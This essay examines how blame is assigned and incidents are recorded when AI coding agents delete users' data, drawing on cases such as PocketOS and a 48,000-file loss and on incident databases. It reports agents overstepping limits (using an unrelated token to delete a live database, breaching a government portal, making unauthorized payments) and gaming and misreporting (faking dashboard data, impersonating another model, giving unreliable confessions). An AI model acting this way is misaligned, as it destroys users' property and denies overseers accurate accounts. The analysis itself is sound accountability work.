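When an automatic check stops an agent from deleting a client list, the list's owner may never learn that it tried. The provider can record every such attempt. Suppose an agent attempts an unwanted deletion once in 100,000 sessions. Almost no user would see this twice, but a provider with a million sessions a day would see about ten cases daily and could look for what they had in common.

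Replit already analyzes its users' sessions this way. At a SaaStr event in 2026, Masad described an internal agent that each night reads the records of everyone using the platform and looks for what is broken. It then drafts changes to the instructions for Replit's coding agent and tests them on users. Masad could not tell Lemkin exactly what had changed between versions, because the system had generated so many changes.

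Such analysis can fix a problem for people who never noticed it, but this depends on what the provider counts as a problem. According to SaaStr, Replit's tests use measures such as users' sentiment and how often they deploy their apps. A salon owner who believes a false report may sound pleased and publish the app, which would look like success on both measures. To catch these cases, a provider would need to compare reports with records, as Yang and colleagues did.

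The provider may also know about a problem before the owner does. According to Plushcap, Replit checks its users' projects for components with newly disclosed security flaws. Owners can look up the results in a security center, but automatic repairs and email alerts are off by default, so the owner of a salon's site might not hear about a flaw that Replit has detected.

Once a provider finds a pattern of misbehavior, it can warn the affected users, change the agent quietly or publish its findings. A quiet change may protect people sooner, and session records contain private material that the provider has good reason to withhold. But without the number of failures and sessions, outsiders can't tell whether the agent has improved or the safeguards have made its failures harder to see.

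Reporting laws cover some serious incidents, but companies decide whether to disclose much of the rest. Anthropic, for example, published its test of dangerous permission prompts, but outsiders cannot know which other results from its session data it has not published.

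## How blame is assigned after an agent causes harm

When the owner of a hair salon finds the client list empty, it may be unclear whether the agent deleted it, why it did so, and who is responsible for the loss. A log can show that the agent deleted the list without showing why. Even a full explanation doesn't settle whether the owner, the platform or the company behind the AI model should pay.

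### Which records settle what happened

The list could be empty because of the agent, a platform fault, an intruder, or a click the owner has forgotten. To show that the agent did it, an investigator usually needs a record of the commands the agent ran and a record from the system that lost the data. If both show the same deletion at the same moment, there is little doubt that the agent was responsible.

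| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session log | The user or the platform | The agent's messages and commands | What other programs did at the same time |
| Version history of the code | The user, or a site such as GitHub | Which changes carry the agent's name | Deletions of live data |
| Log of requests to the database service | The hosting company | When the request arrived and which key it used | Whether an agent, a script or a person sent it |
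| Log of requests to the AI model | The AI provider | What the model received and what it replied | What happened afterwards on the user's computer |

In their audit of 200 apps, Deng and colleagues identified AI-written code by looking for labels in the version history, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. When a client record is deleted, there is usually no such label to show whether an AI did it.

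The hosting company's log has a different gap. In April 2026, an agent deleted a customer's database hosted by Railway. Railway's system carried out the request just as it would have for an ordinary script, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

A user's privacy settings may limit what a provider can look up. In its bug-report form, the maker of the code editor Cursor asks for a request number "with privacy disabled" (Dmitry_Razumovskiy, *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*).

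Programmers with access to detailed records can still blame the wrong program. On 29 March 2026, *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo* (mthwsjc_, 2026) reported that Claude Code was discarding a user's unsaved changes every 10 minutes. The evidence, which *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* (Bob, 2026) called thorough, included more than 95 resets at exact 10-minute intervals, a live demonstration, and a check that seemed to show only Claude Code was touching the project.

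The user later traced the resets to a testing tool they had built themselves and left running. One commenter on Hacker News pointed out that the user could have switched Claude Code off for 10 minutes to see whether the resets stopped. A non-programmer could have done that too. Another commenter noted that the user had checked for competing programs only every tenth of a second, which could miss a fast command.

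The editor an agent runs in can also cause a loss that looks like the agent's work. When Dmitry_Razumovskiy lost changes during an agent session, Cursor replied that an internal operation of the editor appeared to have run the destructive commands. Cursor asked for more records to find what triggered it.

One user reports in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* that a friend's Documents folder emptied on 22 September 2026, the day they first used OpenAI's Codex app. The timing gives good reason to suspect Codex, but a matching deletion command in the session log would be much stronger evidence. The user does cite the log, but as evidence that the agent did not have full access to the computer.

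A non-programmer may also make the opposite mistake and blame an agent's action on a glitch. If the agent's summary doesn't mention a deletion and the owner notices it a week later, the owner may suspect an ordinary bug or a wrong click. The agent might even call the missing data a display problem and offer to repair it. Nobody seems to have measured how often people misread a loss this way, and owners who make this mistake will not report the agent.

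### What a confession is worth

The easiest way for a non-programmer to investigate is to ask the agent, and its answers often sound candid. Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin in 2025 that it had "panicked". In *CRITICAL BUG*, an agent in Google's coding tool Antigravity calls itself "completely and absolutely stupid" after wiping a hard drive.

Another Antigravity user, Saw_Moe, received two explanations in one message. The agent first wrote that it had accidentally run a command that deleted the app's folder, then blamed the command itself, which it said "went rogue".

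A user can use logs to check an agent's confession that it ran a certain command, but not its claim that it panicked.

A language model writes an explanation the way it writes everything else, by producing a likely continuation of the conversation. The conversation now contains the user's accusation and often the rules the agent was supposed to follow, so an apology that lists broken rules is likely whatever caused the deletion. The model can reread the commands in the conversation, but the conversation may not record why it ran them.

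Experiments have shown that a model's explanation of its answer can differ from the cause. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. They justified their choices with plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern.

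Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) compared a model's explanation with its internal calculations. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. The explanation it gave when asked was instead the school method of carrying the one.

What an agent writes before it acts is better evidence, but it can also be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models test questions with hints about the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time.

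Models may have some ability to report on themselves. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic artificially added concepts to a model's internal activity, and its best model noticed and named them about 20% of the time. All these studies used older models and none involved a deletion, so they don't measure how often today's agents explain a deletion correctly. They do show that an explanation can be wrong even when it sounds fluent and sincere.

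The model that explains an action may also be different from the one that took it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that an automatic safety system had switched the session to another Claude model before the deletion. If such a switch happened instead after the deletion but before the user asked about it, the second model would be explaining the first model's action.

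### One deletion, three explanations

Suppose the salon owner tells an agent to delete a folder of test pictures and leave the client photos alone, but the client photos disappear. The agent may have confused the two folders or disregarded the instruction, or a faulty tool may have deleted the wrong folder.

| Explanation | What the log would probably show | A test that would support it |
|---|---|---|
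| Misunderstanding | The agent calls the client photos test pictures, then deletes them | With clearer folder names, the agent deletes the right folder |
| Faulty tool | The agent names the test folder, but the client photos disappear | The same command deletes the wrong folder on another computer |
| Disregard of the instruction | The agent identifies the client photos correctly and deletes them anyway | The agent deletes them equally often with and without the instruction |

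Real cases fit these explanations to varying degrees. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a misunderstanding in which the agent mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup.

*Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows* suggests that a faulty tool caused the harm. A Codex agent issued a command to delete a small temporary folder, and the command passed through several programs. The user thinks the folder's name got lost, causing the last program to delete the whole workspace. The command ran for about 14 seconds before it timed out, a long time to delete a small folder.

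Some deletions do not fit a single category. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes an agent that accidentally created a folder named "~", which is also the symbol for the user's home folder. When the agent tried to delete the stray folder, its command deleted the home folder instead. The tool worked as designed, and the agent chose the right target but wrote the wrong command.

An agent's confession can also suggest a different explanation than the user's instructions do. According to Docker, the investor Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organize a family computer and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. It deleted 15 years of family photos. This looks like disregard of an explicit limit, but in an apology quoted by Futurism, the agent described a misunderstanding, saying its script had deleted what it "thought was a separate empty folder". A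 log showing whether the agent had looked inside the folder first could help decide between the two explanations.

When an agent deletes a salon owner's photos, the best way to find the cause is to restore the project to the moment before the deletion and run the agent again many times, changing one thing at a time. If the agent deletes the photos in 30 of 100 runs, and clearer folder names reduce this to two, confusion about the folders is probably the main cause. If it still deletes them in about 30 runs without the owner's instruction in the prompt, the instruction had little effect. Deng and colleagues replayed projects in a similar way to study security flaws. The owner usually can't run this test, but the platform or AI provider often can.

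Such tests help distinguish error from misalignment. A misaligned AI pursues something other than what its users and developers want, such as finishing a task by any means. It need not have a plan or any wish to do harm. An agent that disregards an instruction is not necessarily misaligned, because in a long session the instruction may have dropped out of the text that the model receives. It would be evidence of misalignment if an agent repeatedly broke limits to finish its work, even when the limits were in that text and it had identified the files correctly.

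### What happened at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, published a long account on X the next day, and a copy survives under the title *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the service used for testing, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It looked for a token, a key that lets a program give instructions to another service, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent used it to make Railway delete the storage volume that held the live database.

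The deletion took nine seconds. The ordinary backups appeared to be gone too, and the most recent copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the recovery took 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes the recovery as apparently complete. The harm was therefore more than a day of disruption and emergency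 work, with probably little or no permanent data loss.

Crane and Railway agree that nobody asked the agent to delete anything, but disagree about what access Railway's tokens gave. Crane wrote that every token had full access. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also offered tokens with narrower access, though he conceded that the sign-up process didn't make it obvious which one to choose.

Crane also asked the agent for an explanation. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had violated "every principle" it was given. Crane treated this answer as proof, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised some skepticism about the details because some came from the chatbot.

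The guess about staging is plausible, but an agent that never considered the live database could have sent the same command. The agent also confessed to more than the evidence supports. One rule it quoted as broken forbids destructive commands in Git, a tool that stores the history of a project's code. The agent deleted the volume through Railway's system, so it did not break the rule as worded, though the rule's purpose may well cover such a deletion.

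A wrong guess would explain why live data was lost, but not why the agent deleted anything at all. Even if the volume had held only test data, the agent would still have used a key it found in an unrelated file to delete it without being asked. A tendency to go beyond the task would explain that behavior. Error and misalignment may both have contributed, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each did.

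An incident record can make a case look more settled than it is. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry written by AI, states that the agent acted "after misinterpreting a routine task", but no published test has established that.

### The case against each party

PocketOS left a powerful token in a file the agent could read, and it had no recent backup outside Railway. In sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a user wrote that other customers should be fine if they didn't leave such a key "in a random file like this guy did". In his defense, Crane says he didn't know what the token could do. He had also chosen one of the most expensive models and written safety rules for the agent, as the companies advise.

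Cursor made the tool that let the model run commands on PocketOS's computer. Crane quotes documentation in which Cursor promises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live systems, but none stopped this one. In Cursor's defense, its software may have had no easy way to detect that this token and volume belonged to the live service. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's article contains no reply from either.

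Anthropic made the model that chose the deletion. Crane had given the agent a rule against guessing, and by its own account it guessed anyway. A model maker can train models to ask before using a token nobody gave them. But Anthropic did not create the token or decide how Railway handles deletions, and the deletion would have failed with a narrower token. Crane left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later post.

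Railway's system carried out the deletion immediately, without asking for confirmation. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but programs that sent the same request did not. Cooper attributed the deletion to a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions. Railway could also point out that automated scripts rely on it to carry out valid requests without confirmation. But it has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

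Each of the four could probably have prevented the loss, so tracing its causes doesn't single out one party. The delay is still the most robust fix, because it works whether a deletion comes from a confused agent, a faulty script or a tired engineer. That gives Railway a large share of responsibility, though fixing a weakness afterwards doesn't prove that having it was negligent.

News coverage made it harder to tell the companies apart. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, says Anthropic operates Cursor, and Leib's article calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor". Readers of either article could easily blame the wrong company.

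Crane runs a software company and could read the command that deleted the data, but he had not known beforehand what the token allowed or how Railway handled backups. A salon owner would have been equally unaware of those risks, but would have found it much harder to work out afterwards which company had done what.

### The 48,000 deleted files

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The agent was repairing software that analyzes past stock-options prices, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

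*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account. The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, or second copy, of the project. An existing script couldn't do this, so the agent wrote its own script to remove the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there.

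The script logged 55,550 deleted files. The developer attributed 7,332 of them to the old mirror, leaving 48,218. The deletion also damaged the local Git history, and there was no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The agent then wrote to the developer, by name, that it had broken something.

This explanation comes from the developer, and nobody has independently confirmed how much was lost. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the developer has since deleted the original Reddit post.

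If the account is right, the agent overstepped much less than the one at PocketOS. Replacing an old copy was a reasonable part of the job, and nothing suggests the agent meant to touch the live files. The mistake was still the agent's, because it wrote the faulty script. A trial run that listed the files to be deleted could have exposed the problem, since the list would have been more than seven times as long as expected.

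Many commenters blamed the developer anyway. SC Media UK reports that they criticized the lack of remote backups. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, sums up the verdict on Reddit as "a classic case of FAFO", slang for taking a foolish risk and suffering the consequences.

Their criticism is consistent with the technical explanation, since the script caused the loss and the missing backup made the files hard to recover. Crane also had no recent independent backup, but he could partly blame a hosting company whose system had failed him. The other developer lost files on their own computer, so there was no hosting company to share the blame.

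A non-programmer is very unlikely to know about junctions, and this developer apparently hadn't anticipated the problem either. Far more people can understand the advice to keep a second copy elsewhere, which may be why discussions turn to backups so quickly, even when the agent made the technical mistake.

### Who responds after AI incidents

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied who responds when AI causes harm, using 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. The database's editors had labeled 163 reports on 48 incidents as responses. The label was supposed to mean that the AI system's developer or deployer (whoever put it into use) had publicly acknowledged the incident.

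Only five of the 163 reports fit that definition. Most of the rest recorded reactions from other people, such as victims and lawmakers, or statements that companies made only after a journalist or regulator asked. Those statements often blamed a user or another company. For example, after a sepsis prediction system made more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it.

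Responses were not more likely when a company could be identified. One organization was both developer and deployer in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. The developer and deployer were both unknown in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with a response. Based on these percentages, about 4% of incidents with a single developer-deployer had a response, compared with about 15% of those where both were unknown.

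The incidents with unknown makers mostly involved deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made fakes of real people, and victims, schools and lawmakers responded by demanding action. These incidents don't show that hiding a company's identity improves accountability.

Richards and colleagues also report tentative evidence that organizations receive more substantial responses than individual users. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages, the company published a blog post. In another case, where Microsoft had harmed an organization, it opened an investigation within a month. A comparison of two incidents can't rule out other reasons for the difference.

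The study covers incidents reported in the news, nearly all in English, and most don't involve coding agents. It also measures who responded, not who deserved the blame. PocketOS fits the study's pattern in one respect, because the victim was a company and Railway investigated, restored the data and changed its product. Crane's post also had more than 6.8 million views. Saw_Moe, who reported a deleted app on a support forum, received an apology, a promise to investigate and advice to file a report through another form.

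AI model developers may be especially hard to hold accountable when another business builds a product on their model. Richards and colleagues found no responses from large technology companies in incidents where other businesses had used those companies' language models. Many non-programmers use agents through an app builder that runs on another company's model.

### What the law covers

The terms of service usually matter first. Software companies commonly disclaim responsibility for lost data, tell users to check AI output, and limit what they will pay, often to the fees the customer recently paid. Under a limit of 12 months' fees, a salon owner who pays $25 a month could recover at most $300 for a lost client list, however valuable it was. Courts don't enforce every such term, and consumers often have stronger protection than businesses.

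Before Railway recovered the data, Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. After the recovery, most of the remaining loss was the cost of the disruption, which liability limits often exclude or restrict.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will help some people who lose data. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so the incidents described here fall outside it. A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that the maker was careless.

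The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use online. It exempts free open-source software developed outside commercial activity. Destroyed or corrupted data counts as damage unless the owner used the data even partly for professional purposes. If the owner can recover the data for free, for instance from a backup, there may be no loss to compensate.

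Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. A loss like that of the Davidovs' family photos could qualify, but PocketOS could not claim because it is a company. The salon owner could claim as an individual, but not for the client list, because it is business data. Since most of Lovable's users intend to make money from their apps, the directive excludes much of what non-programmers on such platforms could lose.

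Its rules on evidence could help claimants who cannot read code or logs. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction during ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

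A company can't use its terms of service to escape this liability, but a court can reduce the compensation if the claimant was partly at fault. Courts will have to decide whether having no backup counts as fault.

### Whether the user should bear the loss

One view is that users should bear the losses an agent causes, even if they can't inspect its work. They chose the agent, benefit from its speed, and know better than any company how valuable their data is. They can also keep a separate copy of that data without knowing how to code. If companies had to pay for every loss, they would raise their prices, and careful users would help pay for losses caused by careless ones. Readers' comments on Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* mostly support this view. One reader wrote that, with or without AI, "backups are a must".

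The opposing view is that companies should not invite people to rely on an agent and then blame them for relying on it. Replit tells new users that they need no technical knowledge. After Cursor's agent wiped a user's main drive, someone advised the user to make the agent ask before each command. The user replied, in *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, that the entire point of letting it run commands automatically was "trusting the agent". Companies can also see failures across many customers, change the default settings, and spread the cost of rare losses over all paying customers.

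The two views differ mostly over what a user can reasonably be expected to know. The case for leaving the loss with the user is strongest when the user knew of a simple precaution that would have worked, such as copying family photos to a separate drive. It is much weaker when the precaution depends on a hidden detail of someone else's product. Crane thought PocketOS was protected and could have learned otherwise only by discovering what an ordinary-looking token could do.

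Reading every line of PocketOS's own code would not have revealed that Railway delayed deletions made through its website but not those made through its programming interface, so reading code matters less here than it might seem. Still, a programmer who skips the diff gives up a check that a non-programmer never had, which is a reason to hold the programmer to a higher standard.

The loss can also harm people who did not choose the agent. PocketOS's customers had to hand over cars without any bookings to check, and a salon's clients might lose their appointments or have their details exposed. They would turn to the salon owner first, whether or not the owner could recover anything from the companies behind the agent.

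## Which incidents reach the public record

If an agent loses a hair salon's client list, the owner may complain to the platform and warn a few clients. Hardly anyone else will learn of the loss unless it enters the public incident record. This record consists of all publicly available reports of AI incidents, whether in databases, news stories, social media posts, issue trackers or company disclosures.

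### Six filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm (detection) and recognize it as an AI failure (attribution). A record of it must exist and survive (recording), and must reach someone who reports it (disclosure). A database must pick up the report (capture), and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

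The table shows how these filters apply to two cases. In the first, Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database in 2025. The second is a hypothetical silent failure on the salon's booking site, modeled on a case from the audit by Deng and colleagues. To clear a login error, the agent adds a second way to log in, with a password written into the code.

| Filter | Lemkin's deleted database | The salon's weakened login |
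|---|---|---|
| Detection | The agent's output says the database appears empty | The login works again, so the owner notices nothing |
| Attribution | The agent admits the deletion | If a stranger later reads the client records, the owner probably blames a hacker |
| Recording | Lemkin takes screenshots | The change stays in the project's history, which the owner can't interpret |
| Disclosure | Lemkin posts on X, and reporters write about it | The owner has nothing to report |
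| Capture | Both of the main databases have entries | No article or post exists for a database to find |
| Scope | A business has clearly suffered harm | A weakness that nobody has exploited may not count as an incident |

Lemkin's case reached the public record, but the record is partly wrong. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an entry written by AI, states that the agent caused permanent data loss and fabricated data to cover up its error. But Lemkin had recovered the data with a rollback, and according to his posts, the agent fabricated data before the deletion.

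If the same deletion happened to someone less prominent, they would probably notice it but not report it publicly. The salon owner would see an empty client list and might well suspect the agent, but would mainly want the list back. A message to the platform's support desk does not create a public report.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that the biases at each stage multiply. The chance that an incident reaches a database is

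P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

where each p is the chance of passing one filter, for incidents that passed all the earlier ones. Suppose a silent failure is half as likely as a visible one to pass each filter. Its chance of reaching the database is then (1/2)⁶, or 1/64, of the visible failure's. Nobody has measured the real values, and the early filters probably account for most of the difference. Once security researchers had found Moltbook's open database, for example, journalists could report it as easily as any deletion.

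A record can also disappear after publication. The developer who reported losing 48,218 files later deleted the Reddit post, and the case survives mainly in news reports. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. This could especially help non-programmers, who are less likely to save such records themselves, but only after someone has decided to investigate.

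### What the incident databases sample

The AI Incident Database depends on people to send it reports. In mid-2026 it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions. Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of 40 each, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the rest. Most submissions are news articles, though some are academic papers, legal filings or social media posts. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit articles they happen to read, while some also use keyword alerts and searches. Human editors review each submission.

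The person who submits a report has therefore usually read about the harm in the news rather than suffered it. The database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The salon's deleted client list would easily qualify, but a contributor is unlikely to learn of it unless someone has published an account.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically takes groups of related articles from a news-tracking service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to an incident. In mid-2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

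These totals include many duplicates. The monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it may count a story that appears a week later as a new incident. It also picks up articles about general trends. When Mengesha and colleagues looked for US cases from 2025 in which chatbots had responded badly to people at risk of self-harm, the monitor returned 77 matching entries. After removing duplicates and trend stories, they had three individual cases. The monitor may likewise count a famous deletion several times, and it misses any that went unreported.

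*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) has the newest combined count. They merged the two databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, and removed duplicates and entries that involved no actual harm. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, with 6,129 from the OECD monitor and 2,872 from the other two. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that all three databases rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries.

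Mengesha and colleagues also estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for that year. The estimate is rough because it extends OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot. A few of the entries also describe many cases at once. Still, the comparison suggests that when a harm is common and private, few cases get their own entry. No comparable estimate seems to exist for agents that delete data.

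### How 3.4 million posts became 698 incidents

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organization in London, searched X for incidents that news-based databases miss. Their search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but their label "scheming-related incident" covers any reported case that shows misaligned or covert behavior, or a precursor of it. An agent that openly ignores an instruction can therefore qualify.

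| Step | What the researchers did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Collected posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting scheming or a strong reaction, and included an image or a link to a shared chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| Pre-screening | Used a fast, cheap language model to discard posts that were clearly irrelevant | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Had Claude Opus 4.6 rate the evidence from 0 to 9, and kept posts that scored at least 5 | 895 posts |
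| Deduplication | Merged posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

To score 5, a post had to include a transcript or screenshot that clearly showed the behavior, and a scheming-related explanation had to be more plausible than a mundane one. The researchers told the model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored exactly 5, and only one scored 8. In that case, an agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the widely used programming library matplotlib, after he rejected its code.

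Two experts rated 52 posts to test the scoring. They agreed with each other at 0.70 on a version of Cohen's kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements, and the model agreed with their consensus at 0.77. That is a good result, but the researchers picked the 52 posts to include examples of each behavior, and genuine cases are much rarer in the full collection. If the model wrongly passed one in every 1,000 of the 183,420 posts, about 183 of the 895 would be false alarms.

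Deduplication can mistakenly combine separate incidents or count the same incident more than once. The researchers first grouped posts with similar descriptions. They then merged groups that involved the same product and type of action within 60 days, if the texts were similar enough, and checked 14 viral incidents by hand. If two strangers lost files to the same agent in the same month, their reports could be counted as one incident.

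The salon owner would have trouble getting the incident into this collection. If the owner posted only "my client list is gone," the post would not match the search, because it doesn't mention AI. If the owner blamed the AI and attached a picture of the blank screen, the post might match the search but would probably fail the scoring, because the picture doesn't show what the agent did. The owner would need to post the agent's messages or commands.

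In several of the collection's listed examples, the AI confessed, though the collection also includes some silent failures. One coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a dashboard, then filled it with fake data so the fix seemed to work. It said it had done this "so you'd stop being angry". Another agent pretended to be a different AI model for seven hours before confessing. Users whose agents never confess may have nothing to post.

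The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed pre-screening rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold. More talk about AI therefore can't explain the whole rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest several other explanations: more capable models, wider use of agents, a greater tendency to misbehave, and changes in how people report. New models and agent tools came out throughout the period, and users may also have become more likely to attach good evidence. The data can't separate these causes, partly because it doesn't include the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred.

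Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses some people. X has a disproportionate number of technology professionals and AI enthusiasts. Confidentiality rules may stop developers from sharing what happened at work, and less technical users may not recognize such behavior as worth reporting. Even so, they found 698 incidents, only a small fraction of which were in the AI Incident Database.

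### Reddit, GitHub and a security company's collection

Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect that a search of Reddit would turn up many more cases. Reddit may suit people without a following, because a post in a forum on the right topic can still find readers. But forums about AI tools mostly attract people already interested in them. The survey by Mittal and colleagues also found almost no link between how often a failure appears on Reddit and how many users have experienced it.

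Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 safety failures in GitHub issues, but these issues come from a narrower group. To file one, a person needs an account on a site made for programmers, and has to find the right project and describe the fault in terms its developers can use. A customer of a hosted app builder would more naturally write to the company's support desk, where the report stays private.

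Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* began with 7,246 records from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, AI safety research, the security press and practitioners' reports. Cyera used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records, and people then reviewed the results. This left 344 verified cases from September 2023 to May 2026 that were relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system harmed an organization without any outside attacker.

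Cyera counts 65 deletions and 23 hidden failures, although its chart shows 69 and 29. On either count, deletions outnumber hidden failures by more than two to one. That gap probably has more to do with which failures people notice than with which ones agents cause. Deng and colleagues found hidden security flaws, just one kind of hidden failure, in most of the apps they audited. Cyera concedes that the types of failure that leave no trace are "almost certainly undercounted".

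Cyera sells security products, so it benefits when businesses worry about agents. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) is part of a series promoting one of these products, Agent Guardian. Its collection of incidents overlaps with the public databases, so it can't independently confirm them. Because it focuses on businesses, it leaves out losses such as the Davidov family's photos.

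Surveys suggest that far more goes wrong than these collections contain. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 53% of organizations surveyed said that agents had exceeded their permissions. Zenity, which sells AI security tools, commissioned the survey. Agents can also exceed their permissions without doing any damage. But if the share is even roughly similar among businesses in general, 344 verified cases in under three years are only a tiny part of what happened.

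### What companies disclose

AI companies decide whether to publish most of the failures they detect. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks agents' reasoning and actions in consequential situations, such as destructive changes, and can stop a conversation. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work. Even so, the system gives OpenAI a count of suspected cases that outsiders don't have.

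OpenAI had reported some cases of misbehaving agents before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. After the break-in, it set up a public page for such cases. In September it confirmed that its agents had filled a German wiki with their own messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks and said nothing. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes an OpenAI statement that neither the company nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment.

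Later that month OpenAI published six cases and introduced a process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). All six arose while the company was training or evaluating unreleased models (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). They are evidence of what agents can do, but they don't come from ordinary users' projects.

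By 16 October OpenAI's page listed 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose most of them until months later. In one June case, an agent got around the access controls on an unnamed government's website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it.

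Also in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. This may be the same incident as the hospital-bed case. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

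Part of such a delay may come from late detection rather than silence. In October, OpenAI published four cases from June, three of which it had not discovered until August or September. Either way, if a government can go about three months without learning that an agent breached one of its systems, a salon owner with nobody to watch the logs has little chance of discovering a breach alone.

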